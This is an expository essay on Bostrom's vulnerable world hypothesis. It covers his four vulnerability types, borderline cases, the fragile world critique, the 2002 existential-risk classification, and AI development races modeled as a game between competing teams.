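Bostrom calls greater caution a weak and limited strategy. It can help against a type 0 vulnerability if the actor who would have used the technology first holds back, but only if less cautious actors do not soon follow. Suppose that twenty laboratories can each run the same fatal experiment, and that each has an independent 90 per cent chance of deciding against it. The chance that all twenty hold back is 12 per cent. If one laboratory becomes certain to hold back, this rises only to 13.5 per cent.

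One actor's caution matters much more when few others could build the technology. No other laboratory could quickly have built its own RHIC, so a delay at Brookhaven would have allowed years of further study. Even in this case, Bostrom sees some pressure from competition, since countries fund large physics experiments partly for prestige.

Review can reduce the chance of an undetected flaw, especially if it produces a separate argument for safety. In the worked example, if a second, fully independent argument were equally reliable, the chance that both are flawed would be one in a million. The flaw term would fall to one in ten billion, a tenth of the calculated risk.

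Ord and colleagues describe three such layers in the LHC's safety case on black holes. First, several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. Second, if they did not evaporate, they probably could not shed their electric charge, and we would already know from charged ones made by cosmic rays whether they were harmful. Third, if they were stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

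Full independence is hard to achieve because reviewers tend to share the same theories. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory later weakened Wilczek's reasons for ruling out black holes at RHIC. Reviewers may also share an interest in the result. Kent proposes including experts who have no stake in the experiment and setting the acceptable level of risk well beforehand. Ord and colleagues suggest that a "red team" try to show that the experiment is dangerous while a "blue team" assesses it objectively, and that each team criticize the other's work.

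Outside criticism improved the Brookhaven review. Kent (2000) notes in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that the reviewers changed their position considerably in a later version. They acknowledged that none of the limits from cosmic rays would apply to strangelets with sufficiently unfortunate properties, and they no longer tried to decide what risk was acceptable.

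Reviewers cannot be relied on to find a danger that depends on undiscovered science. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its true age. He left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered, so checking the calculation more carefully would not have exposed the problem.

Bostrom notes that risk assessment lowers the risk only if it leads to some other countermeasure, and that it can even raise the risk by spreading dangerous information. Once a review has found a danger, global governance could help by making every laboratory stop the work, but it could not have helped reviewers know where to look. Bostrom also acknowledges that leaders with stronger surveillance powers might be more prone to foolish decisions that make such accidents more likely.

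## How to tell the four types apart, and what fits none of them

Bostrom defines each type separately and gives no procedure for deciding which type a case belongs to. The questions below are reconstructed from his definitions. They apply to any technology, or set of technologies, that leads to civilizational devastation by default.

1. If the main actors could have made a binding agreement, would they still have gone ahead, because they wrongly expected more benefit than harm? If so, the vulnerability is type 0.
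2. If not, does the harm depend on people with rare motives, who would act even at high cost to themselves? If so, it is type 1.
3. If ordinary motives are enough, can a single actor devastate civilization? If so, it is type 2a. If it takes a great many actors who each do a little damage, it is type 2b.

Asking whether anyone wanted the harm would not separate the types, since nobody who drives a car wants a hotter planet.

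| Type | Who acts | How many it takes | Motive | Missing governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | Normally responsible users of a new technology | One may be enough | Expected benefit, with the danger overlooked | Neither kind would reveal the danger |
| **1** | Individuals or small groups | From one to thousands, out of a great many who could | Rare and destructive | Preventive policing, plus global governance if some states refuse to police |
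| **2a** | States and other powerful organizations | One may be enough | Ordinary, such as fear or gain | Global governance |
| **2b** | People and companies everywhere | A great many | Ordinary, such as money or convenience | Global governance, and sometimes stronger policing |

Bostrom claims only that closing both governance gaps would stabilize "most" vulnerabilities, and type 0 is the obvious exception. A remedy for one type can also worsen another. Ćirković fears that expanding surveillance would lead to totalitarianism and radicalize more people, which would add to the dangers of types 1 and 2a. The same surveillance might work well against type 2b, because it could detect widespread or prolonged activity.

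### "Castle Bravissimo"

In "Castle Bravissimo", Bostrom's alternative history, the first nuclear explosion ignites the atmosphere. Bostrom does not consider this a clean example of type 0, even though it looks like a pure accident.

Suppose careful calculations had left a 1 per cent chance of ignition, and physicists needed ten more years to settle the matter. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program, would presumably have wanted humanity to wait. ("And if 10 years, why not permanently", Bostrom adds in a note.) But they would also have feared that Germany was building a bomb, and that a 1 per cent risk of destroying the world would not stop Hitler.

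The pressure to test could be strong, as some illustrative numbers show. Suppose the Americans thought Germany had a 50 per cent chance of testing a bomb within the ten years if they waited. A German test would be as dangerous as an American one, so waiting would only halve the risk of ignition, from 1 to 0.5 per cent. It would also create an almost 50 per cent chance that only Nazi Germany would have nuclear weapons. If an American test would prevent that, testing has the lower expected loss as long as a Nazi monopoly is at least about 1 per cent as bad as the end of humanity. If the chance of a German test were 90 per cent, that threshold would drop to about 0.1 per cent.

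With a binding agreement, both countries could have waited and learned the answer. The disaster would therefore come from a coordination failure, which rules out type 0. Fear of an enemy is an ordinary motive, and one government is enough to set off the explosion, so the case is type 2a. Nobody wants the harm, but each government has an incentive to impose a risk on everyone else, which Bostrom calls a risk externality.

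The type depends on what people believe about the danger as well as on the physics. If the calculations had wrongly shown no danger, even cooperating governments would have gone ahead, and the same explosion would be type 0. The rival also does not have to be as reckless as people fear. According to Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed a runaway chain reaction with Hitler. Bostrom notes that this may have further dampened Hitler's enthusiasm for the bomb.

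The 1 per cent in this story reflects uncertainty about whether the air can burn. In "Castle Bravissimo" it can, so a test is certain to end the world. If a technology instead had a true 1 per cent chance of disaster at each use, civilization would probably survive the first use, and the cumulative risk would reach 50 per cent after about 69 uses. The definition of type 2a seems to cover both situations, but a single use of the second technology would not make devastation "extremely likely", as the vulnerable world hypothesis requires.

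### Borderline cases

Bostrom suggests in a note that type 0 can be treated as type 1 with zero malicious actors. This makes sense as a way of counting attackers, but it is a poor guide to remedies, because screening and policing are meant to find people with bad intentions, and a type 0 case involves none.

Small laboratories can also cause accidents, and the model in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* counts these together with deliberate attacks. Suppose a million laboratories can make a pathogen that would devastate civilization. Each year, each laboratory has a one in ten million chance of releasing it on purpose and a one in a million chance of releasing it by accident. The chance of at least one release within a year is about 10 per cent from deliberate attacks alone and 67 per cent when accidents are included.

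These accidents are hard to classify. They are not type 0 if the laboratories would have agreed to strict controls on everyone, and they are not type 1 because they involve no malice. They resemble type 2a in that a single laboratory can devastate civilization, but they also resemble type 2b, since each laboratory adds only a tiny risk for ordinary reasons such as profit or curiosity. The remedy would be similar to that for type 1, because the authorities would have to watch every laboratory closely.

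Even the "surprising strangelets" scenario, Bostrom's cleaner example of type 0, may involve some coordination failure. Officials who fund physics may care more about satisfying scientific curiosity, and less about safety or practical benefits, than the taxpayers whose money they spend. These priorities and the competition for national prestige could together lead to more collider experiments than a well-coordinated world would choose. Kent describes a related problem in how physicists judged the danger. The people in charge of the machines chose which scientists to consult, and those scientists applied their own standards of acceptable risk, which may not match general opinion.

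Bostrom considers this a smaller complication than the wartime rivalry in "Castle Bravissimo". But most large technological projects involve some competition for money or prestige, so purely type-0 accidents may be rare. It would be more accurate to ask how much of a disaster was due to bad luck and how much to poor coordination.

Another note describes regimes that together cross the threshold for devastation by killing their own people. Today such killing would usually backfire by provoking revolts and wrecking the economy. Bostrom imagines that an AI police force could suppress all resistance and robots could replace the workers. He adds that the same inventions would often weaken a ruler's motive for mass killing, since the police could keep the ruler in power without it and automation could produce enough for everyone to live well.

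Bostrom calls this a special case of type 2a, but it fits poorly. He says in his main text that in type 2a some actor can devastate civilization by itself. Hardly any regime could do this by killing only its own citizens. Even India's government would have to kill five in six of its citizens to reach 15 per cent of the world's population. The regimes also have no coordination problem, because none of them loses when another kills its own population. Global governance would help only if it included the power to intervene inside a state, which goes beyond settling conflicts between states.

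### One technology, several types

The types classify vulnerabilities, and one technology can create more than one type. Nuclear weapons appear in Bostrom's examples of type 1 ("easy nukes"), type 2a ("safe first strike") and, with the qualification above, type 0. Biological weapons could likewise create a type 1 vulnerability if small groups can make them, and a type 2a vulnerability if they give states a reason to attack first. Calling a technology "type 1" is therefore incomplete without saying who has it and what they stand to gain.

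A vulnerability can also change type as people learn about it. In the chlorofluorocarbon variant of "worse global warming", nobody at first knows that the chemicals cause delayed warming, so even a well-coordinated world would use them, which matches type 0. Once scientists discover the danger, people who keep using the chemicals because they are cheap create a type 2b problem. If the damage is already irreversible by then, the case remains type 0.

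Bostrom's definitions do not exclude one another. A world could contain both a few states with reasons to attack and thousands of people able to destroy a city, and it would then need the remedies for both vulnerabilities. A reader who works through the reconstructed questions will miss such overlaps, because the sequence stops at the first "yes".

### A middling number of actors

Bostrom's examples involve either a handful of powerful actors or a very large number of weak ones. The table below shows intermediate cases. It assumes, for illustration, that every actor can devastate civilization alone and that each decides independently. Each figure is the chance that at least one actor does so within ten years.

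| Actors able to do it | Yearly chance per actor: one in a million | Yearly chance per actor: one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.009% | 9% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 99% |
| 1 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 500 organizations, a one in a million chance is too small to make devastation likely, but a one in a thousand chance makes it nearly certain. The higher chance could reflect a weak temptation that almost every organization resists almost every year. The danger would then require neither the very rare motives of type 1 nor incentives strong enough to move most actors.

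Read literally, type 2a covers this case, because its definition requires only that powerful actors "face incentives". The usual remedies would need adjusting, since improving relations among 500 organizations is much harder than improving them between two superpowers. But 500 organizations are few enough to license and inspect, so the world could perhaps manage without monitoring everyone.

Counting states can also understate how many people could launch an attack. Bostrom cites Ellsberg's later claim that, for a significant part of the Cold War, the United States delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons several levels down the chain of command. Still more officers could physically launch them without that authority. During the attempted coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three Soviet "nuclear briefcases", the devices used to authorize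 a launch. A type 2a danger between governments can therefore include something like a type 1 danger within each of them. Ćirković, by contrast, suggests that even a type 1 attack probably requires a minimum number of people working together.

There is also a gap between types 2a and 2b. Suppose it took fifty actors to reach Bostrom's threshold for devastation, each causing a fiftieth of the deaths, or about 25 million. No actor could devastate civilization alone, as type 2a requires, but each would do far more than the slight harm that type 2b describes. Bostrom's treatment of murderous regimes suggests that he would extend type 2a to cover this case.

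Cases in which well-meaning actors fail to coordinate are harder to classify. Bostrom and two colleagues use the term "unilateralist's curse" for situations in which many actors share the same goals but judge the evidence differently, so that the most optimistic one decides for all. In the earlier example of twenty laboratories, each 90 per cent likely to decide against a fatal experiment, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one runs it. If they voted instead, the chance of a majority in favor would be less than one in a million. Because a vote would almost certainly prevent the disaster, the case isn't strictly type 0. Nobody is malicious or needs to gain at another's expense. One could call it type 2a by counting the expected benefit to humanity as an incentive, but the laboratories might solve the problem by sharing information and agreeing to vote, without any power to punish.

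### What the definitions leave out

Bostrom does not claim that the four types cover every danger, and he deliberately excludes natural disasters. He also describes a "bleeding world hypothesis", on which the world is constantly losing a great deal of value, for example because people die of old age. On that view, the worst damage might come from natural processes that technology could stop, and delaying progress would mean losing much more value. His scheme also assumes a recognizably human range of motives, whereas *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* would also count machine intelligences that possessed the technology.

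Most published criticism concerns Bostrom's remedies rather than the types. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to treating speculative risks as security threats, because a threat is direct and looming while a risk may be distant and uncertain. If governments can take emergency measures whenever harm is merely possible, they may never have a reason to stop. This objection is relevant to all four types because each begins with something that might be invented.

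Hobson and Corry also argue that speaking of "humanity" as one thing to protect can hide large inequalities in who creates the dangers and who suffers from them. They are criticising a wider field of research, but Bostrom's threshold illustrates the point. A technology that killed everyone in South America would kill about 5 per cent of the world's people, a third of his 15 per cent benchmark. It would belong to one of the four types only if someone judged the harm, for another reason, to be as bad as the deaths of 15 per cent. The threshold suits Bostrom's question about drastic global measures, but it makes the scheme unsuitable as a general list of technological catastrophes.

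### The fragile world hypothesis

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), David Manheim proposes a "fifth possibility", in which white and gray balls accumulate until the systems that depend on them become so fragile that civilization collapses by default, without any single invention causing it. He hypothesizes that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will increase until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. An early draft, *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World*, dates from 2018, the year before Bostrom's article appeared in *Global Policy*.

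The simplest version of the argument concerns a system that fails if any of its parts fails. If the parts fail independently with probabilities F₁ to Fₙ, the probability that the system fails is:

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − Fₙ)

If each part has a 1 per cent chance of failing, a system of 10 parts has a 10 per cent chance of failing, one of 100 parts has a 63 per cent chance, and one of 500 parts has a 99 per cent chance. A traditional farm needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and the family could often borrow from neighbors. A modern farm may need satellites, specialized chips and remote servers, and a single fault in these can affect many farms at once.

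Shared suppliers can be hard to notice. After the Japanese tsunami of 2011, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory, which had shut down. Going back to an older method may be impossible because the equipment and the skilled workers are gone. Manheim adds that moderate spending on reliability can make matters worse, because when failures are rarer, people keep connecting systems and the eventual failure is larger.

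Manheim lists three assumptions and accepts that the hypothesis is false if any of them is:

- new technology continues to favor efficiency over resilience in at least one critical system, such as agriculture;
- economic growth does not produce such abundance that resilience becomes easy to afford;
- some weaknesses remain hard to find before they cause a failure.

Even then, collapse requires that people cannot return to simpler systems, that failures are rare enough for complexity to build up, and that these failures spread or happen at the same time. The evidence supports the mechanism better than it supports inevitable collapse. A paint shortage is far less severe than the collapse of civilization, and Manheim concedes that engineers have made computer networks resilient by design. The formula also leaves out backups and repairs.

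Bostrom's scheme can cover much of this. Companies invest too little in resilience because a company can lose no more than its own worth, while its failure also harms others. Manheim compares this to Bostrom's climate example, and it has the structure of type 2b. The definition of type 2b refers to a "level of technology", so no single technology has to be responsible. If even well-coordinated companies and governments overlooked a fatal weakness, the case would be type 0, with the whole system counted as the technology. This fits Bostrom's broad use of "technology", which includes organizational techniques. Nielsen likewise argues that the hypothesis is about whole sets of technologies, since fire is much less dangerous in a society with fire-resistant materials, firefighters and suitable laws.

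Manheim too regards fragile worlds as a kind of vulnerable world. Restricting technology and strengthening global governance would plausibly help, but preventive policing and changes in people's motives would not. Manheim would also fund more research into technologies that increase resilience. Research on such dangers continues, for example in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025). A topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, links the hypothesis to the idea of a "global polycrisis", in which crises in several global systems become entangled.

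The four types do not capture the role of the shock, however. In "worse global warming", accumulated emissions cause the devastation directly, whereas in a fragile world accumulated technology only removes the margin of safety, and a war, a software fault or even a natural disaster then triggers the devastation. Fragility can therefore make the other vulnerabilities worse. If losing a few cities were enough to collapse the world's food supply, "moderately easy nukes", which Bostrom thinks might fall short of type 1, could then qualify.

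## From the 2002 classification of existential risks to the 2019 types

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) classified the dangers facing humanity by how bad the disasters are and how they end. The four types in Bostrom's 2019 paper on vulnerable worlds sort disasters by cause instead.

### Six kinds of risk and four bad endings

Bostrom first sorts risks by scope and intensity, and gives an example of each combination. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which can be one person, a local population or all of humanity. Intensity is how badly each member would suffer, and it is either endurable or terminal. People can recover from an endurable disaster or learn to cope with it, while a terminal one kills them or permanently ruins their chance of living as they hope to.

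| | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| **Personal** | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| **Local** | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| **Global** | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Terminal disasters include some that aren't fatal, such as a life sentence in prison. Endurable disasters can still be terrible. Bostrom includes a conventional world war and even a decade-long Nazi-style empire among them, because humanity could eventually recover.

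Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom divides them by outcome, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper":

- In a bang, intelligent life goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, either by accident or through deliberate destruction.
- In a crunch, human life continues but never reaches posthumanity, Bostrom's word for a society of beings whose technology has greatly extended their abilities and life spans.
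- In a shriek, a posthuman society arises but achieves only a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilization gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything of value.

In 2013, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom replaced his 2002 categories with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. He defined the new categories in terms of technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest achievable, instead of posthumanity. The old and new categories match only roughly. For example, a slow extinction was not a bang, but it counts as human extinction. A decline that is already unavoidable when humanity reaches maturity counts as flawed realization, while subsequent ruination means that prospects were good at maturity but later events destroyed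 them.

### Sorting the 2002 scenarios by type

Bostrom's 2002 paper describes 19 specific scenarios and adds "something unforeseen" to each of the four categories. The table below assigns eight of the scenarios to the 2019 types. This sorting is an interpretation and does not come from Bostrom.

| Scenario | 2002 ending | 2019 type | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen | Bang | 1 | One malicious person or group may be enough |
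| Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | Bang | 1, or 2a between states | Individuals could release self-copying robots, and states could fight with them |
| Nuclear war | Bang or crunch | 2a | A few states have the weapons, and fear gives them a reason to strike |
| "Gray goo" | Bang | 0, or 2a under military pressure | Self-copying robots escape by accident |
| Physics disasters | Bang | 0 | An experiment has an effect that nobody expected |
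| Runaway warming | Bang | 2b | Billions of small emissions add up |
| Badly programmed superintelligence | Bang or shriek | 0, or 2a in a race | Developers give it the wrong goals by mistake |
| Evolutionary erosion of values | Whimper | 2b, loosely | Many actors each gain by giving up things they value |

Even scenarios listed under only one type in the table can change type with the circumstances. In 2002 Bostrom imagined "a tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" creating a doomsday virus. A terrorist or lunatic suggests type 1, but a tyrant might act for ordinary reasons of state, which would suggest type 2a. Someone could also create such a virus by accident. Shortly before 2002, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for pest control produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones.

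The erosion of values is the hardest scenario to place. Bostrom imagines a future of machine intelligences and "uploads", minds transferred from brains to computers, which can copy themselves almost instantly and therefore evolve quickly. Those that spend resources on "hobbies", valued but unproductive activities such as play, fall behind those that do not. If hobbyists started as half the population and grew by 1.8 per cent a year while the rest grew by 2 per cent, their share would fall to about 12 per cent after a thousand years.

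A society could tax everyone else to support its hobbyists, but less generous societies would then outcompete it. Bostrom thinks the only solution may be a singleton, a world order with a single highest decision-making agency. He developed the term in a 2006 paper. Both the incentives and the remedy resemble those of type 2b. The scenario fits that type only loosely, because nobody need die and the economy might boom. The result counts as devastation only if one judges the lost values to matter that much.

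### Scenarios that no longer fit

The 2019 types exclude asteroid impacts, hostile aliens and natural disease because no human invention causes them, although travel, trade in food and crowded cities help disease spread. Bostrom used an estimate in 2002 that a body at least a kilometer wide hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, and that human extinction would probably require one of 3 to 10 kilometers. Technology can also remove natural dangers, and Bostrom gives the example of deflecting meteors.

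The 2002 list includes the possibility that humanity lives in a computer simulation and that whoever runs it shuts it down. None of the types would apply if they did so for reasons of their own, but the case would be type 0 if a new human technology unexpectedly prompted the shutdown.

Another 2002 scenario, "technological arrest", is almost the opposite of a black ball. In this scenario, the step to posthumanity proves too difficult, and the loss comes from failing to invent the necessary technology.

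The 2019 types leave out a permanent world tyranny because a world with such a government would already have left the semi-anarchic default condition. The scheme therefore doesn't cover the worst way its own remedy, global governance, could fail.

Leaving out natural causes excludes little of the risk, by Bostrom's estimates. In 2002 he judged that human activity was behind the top risks in all four categories. In 2019 he still thought that technological dangers plausibly outweighed natural ones, but he considered this less clear for devastation than for existential catastrophe. That makes sense, because natural disasters that kill 15 per cent of humanity are presumably more common than those that kill everyone.

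### How the two schemes fit together

The 2002 scheme sorts disasters by how they end, and the 2019 types add a second way to sort the same disasters. Every type can end in a bang, and a single type can have several possible endings. For example, a type 2a nuclear war would be a bang if it killed everyone, and a crunch if the survivors never rebuilt an advanced civilization. If they did rebuild, the war would be a global endurable disaster by the 2002 definitions, but it would still count as civilizational devastation by the 2019 definition if it had killed 15 per cent of humanity.

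People can better judge how much is at stake if they know how a catastrophe would end, and the type of vulnerability helps them decide where to intervene. A government that knows only that an engineered virus would cause a bang cannot tell whether to screen biologists or negotiate with rival states.

The schemes also differ in how they treat uncertainty. In 2002 Bostrom called the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, the first man-made existential risk. It could not have ignited the atmosphere, but the people involved could not be certain of that, and risk in this sense depends on what people know. A type 0 vulnerability requires a technology that really would devastate civilization by default, so the Trinity test does not qualify. For his type 0 example, "Castle Bravissimo", Bostrom had to imagine different laws of physics.

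### What was already there in 2002

Many of the ideas behind the 2019 types appear in the earlier paper's discussion of nanotechnology. Bostrom tentatively ranked its deliberate misuse as the most likely cause of a bang. He expected that tiny self-copying robots able to consume the biosphere would be considerably easier to build than a defense against them. This would create a "period of vulnerability", an idea he later generalized to vulnerabilities that open and close. The robots would need neither rare isotopes nor large factories, so he thought "rogue nations", hate groups and perhaps "lone psychopaths" would eventually get them. These actors are an early version of what the 2019 paper calls the apocalyptic residual.

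Even with a defense against terrorists, states with nanotechnology could still go to war with each other. Bostrom described two kinds of instability in their rivalry. Under arms race instability, each state has an overriding incentive to build more weapons. Under crisis instability, each has an overriding incentive to strike first, which is the problem in "safe first strike".

The 2002 paper contains a rough version of the semi-anarchic default condition. Bostrom wrote that bans on technology are very hard to enforce in a world with "lots of autonomous powers and relatively limited surveillance". Imperfect enforcement might be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but with robots that copy themselves in nature, "even a single breach could be terminal". Most type 2b vulnerabilities differ from the worst cases of type 1 in the same way.

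Bostrom also noticed that accidents and deliberate acts can be hard to separate. Engineers could make gray goo very unlikely, for instance by making the robots depend on a chemical not found in the wild. But military rivals might accept a serious risk of accidents, as the nuclear powers did by keeping large arsenals on hair-trigger alert. They might even make their weapons risky on purpose, to frighten an opponent. By 2019 Bostrom had a better distinction, between bad luck and coordination failure, and it puts such accidents in type 2a.

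In 2002, Bostrom argued that a powerful state or coalition should be ready, as a last resort, to attack a country that refused to regulate a technology likely to destroy the biosphere. He said the attackers should use no more force than necessary and perhaps compensate the population. He also wrote that respect for national sovereignty is "not a legitimate excuse" for failing to act against a major existential risk. In the 2019 paper, he does not repeat the call for preemptive strikes, but he accepts that a dominant superpower could in theory stabilize the world by imposing its will in an emergency.

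This proposal fits badly with Bostrom's own worry about crisis instability. A well-armed state that expects to be attacked over its research has a reason to strike first, so a policy of preemption could create a type 2a vulnerability. The policy would be safer against a weak country, but economic pressure is also more likely to be enough there.

### Relinquishment and differential technological development

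Bostrom argues that technological relinquishment, which means giving up invention to avoid its dangers, fails as a general policy for two reasons. It is unrealistic, because "technology" in his broad sense includes ideas and institutions, so nearly everyone in the world would have to stop all inventive work. It would also do so much harm that he counts it as an existential catastrophe in its own right, the kind his 2013 scheme calls permanent stagnation.

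The argument that halting technological development would lose too much relies on the stricter 2002 standard. A halt that preserved today's living standards would not meet either 2019 benchmark, because it would not kill 15 per cent of humanity or halve world GDP. It would be a catastrophe only for those who, like Bostrom, place enormous value on what humanity could become. The argument that a halt is infeasible is stronger because it does not depend on that value. In 2002 Bostrom already thought it probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential.

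Bostrom thinks people can influence the speed and order in which technologies arrive. His principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers from nature or from other technologies. The principle originally concerned existential risk, but in 2019 he extended it to technologies that could devastate civilization without causing an existential catastrophe.

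The principle can help even if people will eventually develop every possible technology. Suppose a new weapon brings a 1 per cent risk of disaster every month until a defense is ready. If the defense is ready 24 months after the weapon, the total risk is 21.4 per cent. Delaying the weapon by six months, or finishing the defense six months sooner, reduces it to 16.5 per cent.

Scientists often say that if they do not make a discovery, someone else will. Bostrom replies that their work still affects when the discovery is made, and that even a month can matter. If their work made no difference to the timing, he argues, it would be a waste of effort and they should stop for that reason.

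In biology, Bostrom would promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective equipment and better monitoring of outbreaks, and would delay biological weapons. He also advises against work on laser enrichment of uranium and on any geoengineering that would let individuals drastically alter the climate. In 2002 he included surveillance and superintelligence among the technologies to promote. Superintelligence was dangerous too, but he wanted it to arrive before advanced nanotechnology because it could speed up the defenses, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

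Bostrom admits that the principle is difficult to apply. One difficulty appears in his 2002 discussion, where he treats an advance as neutral if it helps attackers and defenders equally, unless "countries we identify as responsible" make it, in which case it is an advantage. Since most governments consider themselves responsible, rivals could all use this exception to justify an arms race.

A reader's comment on *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, a forum post about the 2018 draft, usefully changes the urn metaphor so that drawing a white ball can lighten the balls still in the urn. For example, a century of medical progress has lowered the risk of a man-made pandemic. The order in which people draw the balls therefore matters. But some balls may stay black whatever else people draw. Bostrom concedes that differential development doesn't solve such cases, or those where a defense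 is merely much harder to develop than the weapon.

### World government as danger and remedy

In 2002 Bostrom listed world government among the possible causes of existential catastrophe. A fundamentalist religious or ecological movement might take over the world, prevent revolts with advanced surveillance or mind control, and stop progress for good. He classified this outcome as a crunch and compared it to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. An intolerant world government that allowed posthumanity but realized little of its promise would be a shriek. In 2019 he presented surveillance and global governance as the two general remedies for civilizational vulnerabilities.

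Both papers present world government as a possible safeguard and a possible danger, so Bostrom did not simply change his mind. In 2002 he also called for an international security system to prevent arms races, and he suggested a democratic world government as one form a singleton could take. In 2019 he also warned that a captured world government could end political progress. The more important change is in what he compares world government with. In 2002 he recommended "Maxipok", the rule of thumb of maximizing the probability of avoiding existential disaster. By this rule, a permanent tyranny is among the worst outcomes, but a war that kills a fifth of humanity matters much less if the survivors recover.

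Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose the default condition carries a 20 per cent chance of devastation, and that after devastation humanity would have a 10 per cent chance of never recovering. Suppose also that a world government would reduce the chance of devastation to 5 per cent but add a 3 per cent chance of permanent tyranny.

| | Default condition | World government |
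|---|---|---|
| Devastation, including tyranny | 20% | about 8% |
| Existential catastrophe, including tyranny | 2% | about 3.5% |

Someone who wanted to avoid devastation would choose the world government, but someone who followed Maxipok would reject it. The lower 2019 threshold therefore makes drastic measures look better, unless one gives extra weight to irreversible harms.

Bostrom's 2002 estimates do not settle the choice. He thought crunches much less likely than bangs but gave shrieks "substantial probability", and both estimates were judgments. Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that existing institutions would handle the task well. He worries that they handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and mentions policymakers' poor response to the more extreme fears about nanotechnology. He would prioritize improving governance itself, so that the world could gain the benefits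 with fewer of the drawbacks.

Another commenter on the 2018 forum post argues that a world government could hardly arise, because everyone outside an emerging global power would feel threatened and attack it. Even an established one would have to spend much of its strength on staying in control. If this is right, permanent tyranny is less of a danger, but global governance is also harder to rely on as a remedy.

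### How the hypothesis widened

An earlier version of the vulnerable world hypothesis was much narrower. In his 2017 slides *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, Bostrom defined it as the claim that at some level of technology "offense strongly dominates defense", meaning that any small group of reasonably competent people with the technology could destroy the world, whatever anyone else did afterwards. He listed biotechnology, nanotechnology and a doomsday device as possible examples, each with a question mark.

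The slides discussed how openly AI developers should share their work. Bostrom observed that openness shrinks the leading developer's advantage, perhaps from a couple of years to a few months. He listed several assumptions under which this could end in disaster, one of which was that the hypothesis would hold after advanced AI arrived.

The self-copying robots in the 2002 classification and "moderately easy bio-doom" both fit the 2017 definition exactly. "Easy nukes", the opening example of the 2019 paper, does not fit, because a group with one bomb cannot destroy the world. "Worse global warming" fits even less, since it involves no attack. The 2017 definition also covers only what people could do, not what they want to do. If any small group could destroy the world but none ever wanted to, the 2017 hypothesis would be true, while the 2019 hypothesis might still be false.

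By 2018 Bostrom had a much broader version. That year's working paper defined all four types in the same words as the published article, and its hypothesis included the condition about leaving the semi-anarchic default. The paper covered incentives and accidents as well as attacks, which could be many separate ones or a single fatal one. One reader of the forum post asked how it related to *Handling destructive technology*, a blog post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that seemed to anticipate some of the paper's key ideas.

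The broader hypothesis is probably more likely to be true, because more kinds of technology could make it so, but for the same reason it gives less guidance on what to do. Anyone who accepted the 2017 version would know that the danger came from small groups, whereas a person could accept the 2019 version only because of "worse global warming". That person would have good reason to want stronger cooperation between states, but hardly any reason to want everyone to wear a camera around their neck.

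## AI races as a type 2a vulnerability

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to build the most capable AI first, in which a developer that spends time on safety can lose the lead. Bostrom places such races in type 2a. In a note to the discussion of "Castle Bravissimo", he describes a leading developer who must either launch an AI before it is safe or yield to a rival willing to take more risk.

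### The leading developer's dilemma

As in "Castle Bravissimo", the harm is a risk externality. No developer wants a disaster, but each wants the profit, prestige or security that comes with being first. The case is type 2a rather than type 0 because developers would take the extra time if they could make a binding agreement.

Even a developer who cares only about avoiding disaster may launch its AI early if it expects a less careful rival to launch first. Suppose its AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if launched today, but only a 2 per cent chance after another year of safety work. If the rival launches first during that year, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. If the developer thinks this launch is 80 per cent likely, waiting carries a total risk of 16.4 per cent, so launching today looks safer. Waiting is safer only if the rival's chance of launching first is below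 about 44 per cent. If both agreed to wait and used the year equally well, the risk would be 2 per cent.

This reasoning is easy to abuse. Two rivals may each believe that their own AI carries a 10 per cent risk and that the other's carries a 20 per cent risk. At least one of them is wrong, but both will feel justified in launching.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the dilemma as a game between n teams. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That team's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

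Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum µ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Taking complete precautions lowers a team's score by one point. If µ is 10, the skill gap between two teams is usually larger than one point, so skipping precautions rarely changes the winner. If µ is 0.5, skipping precautions can always make up the difference.

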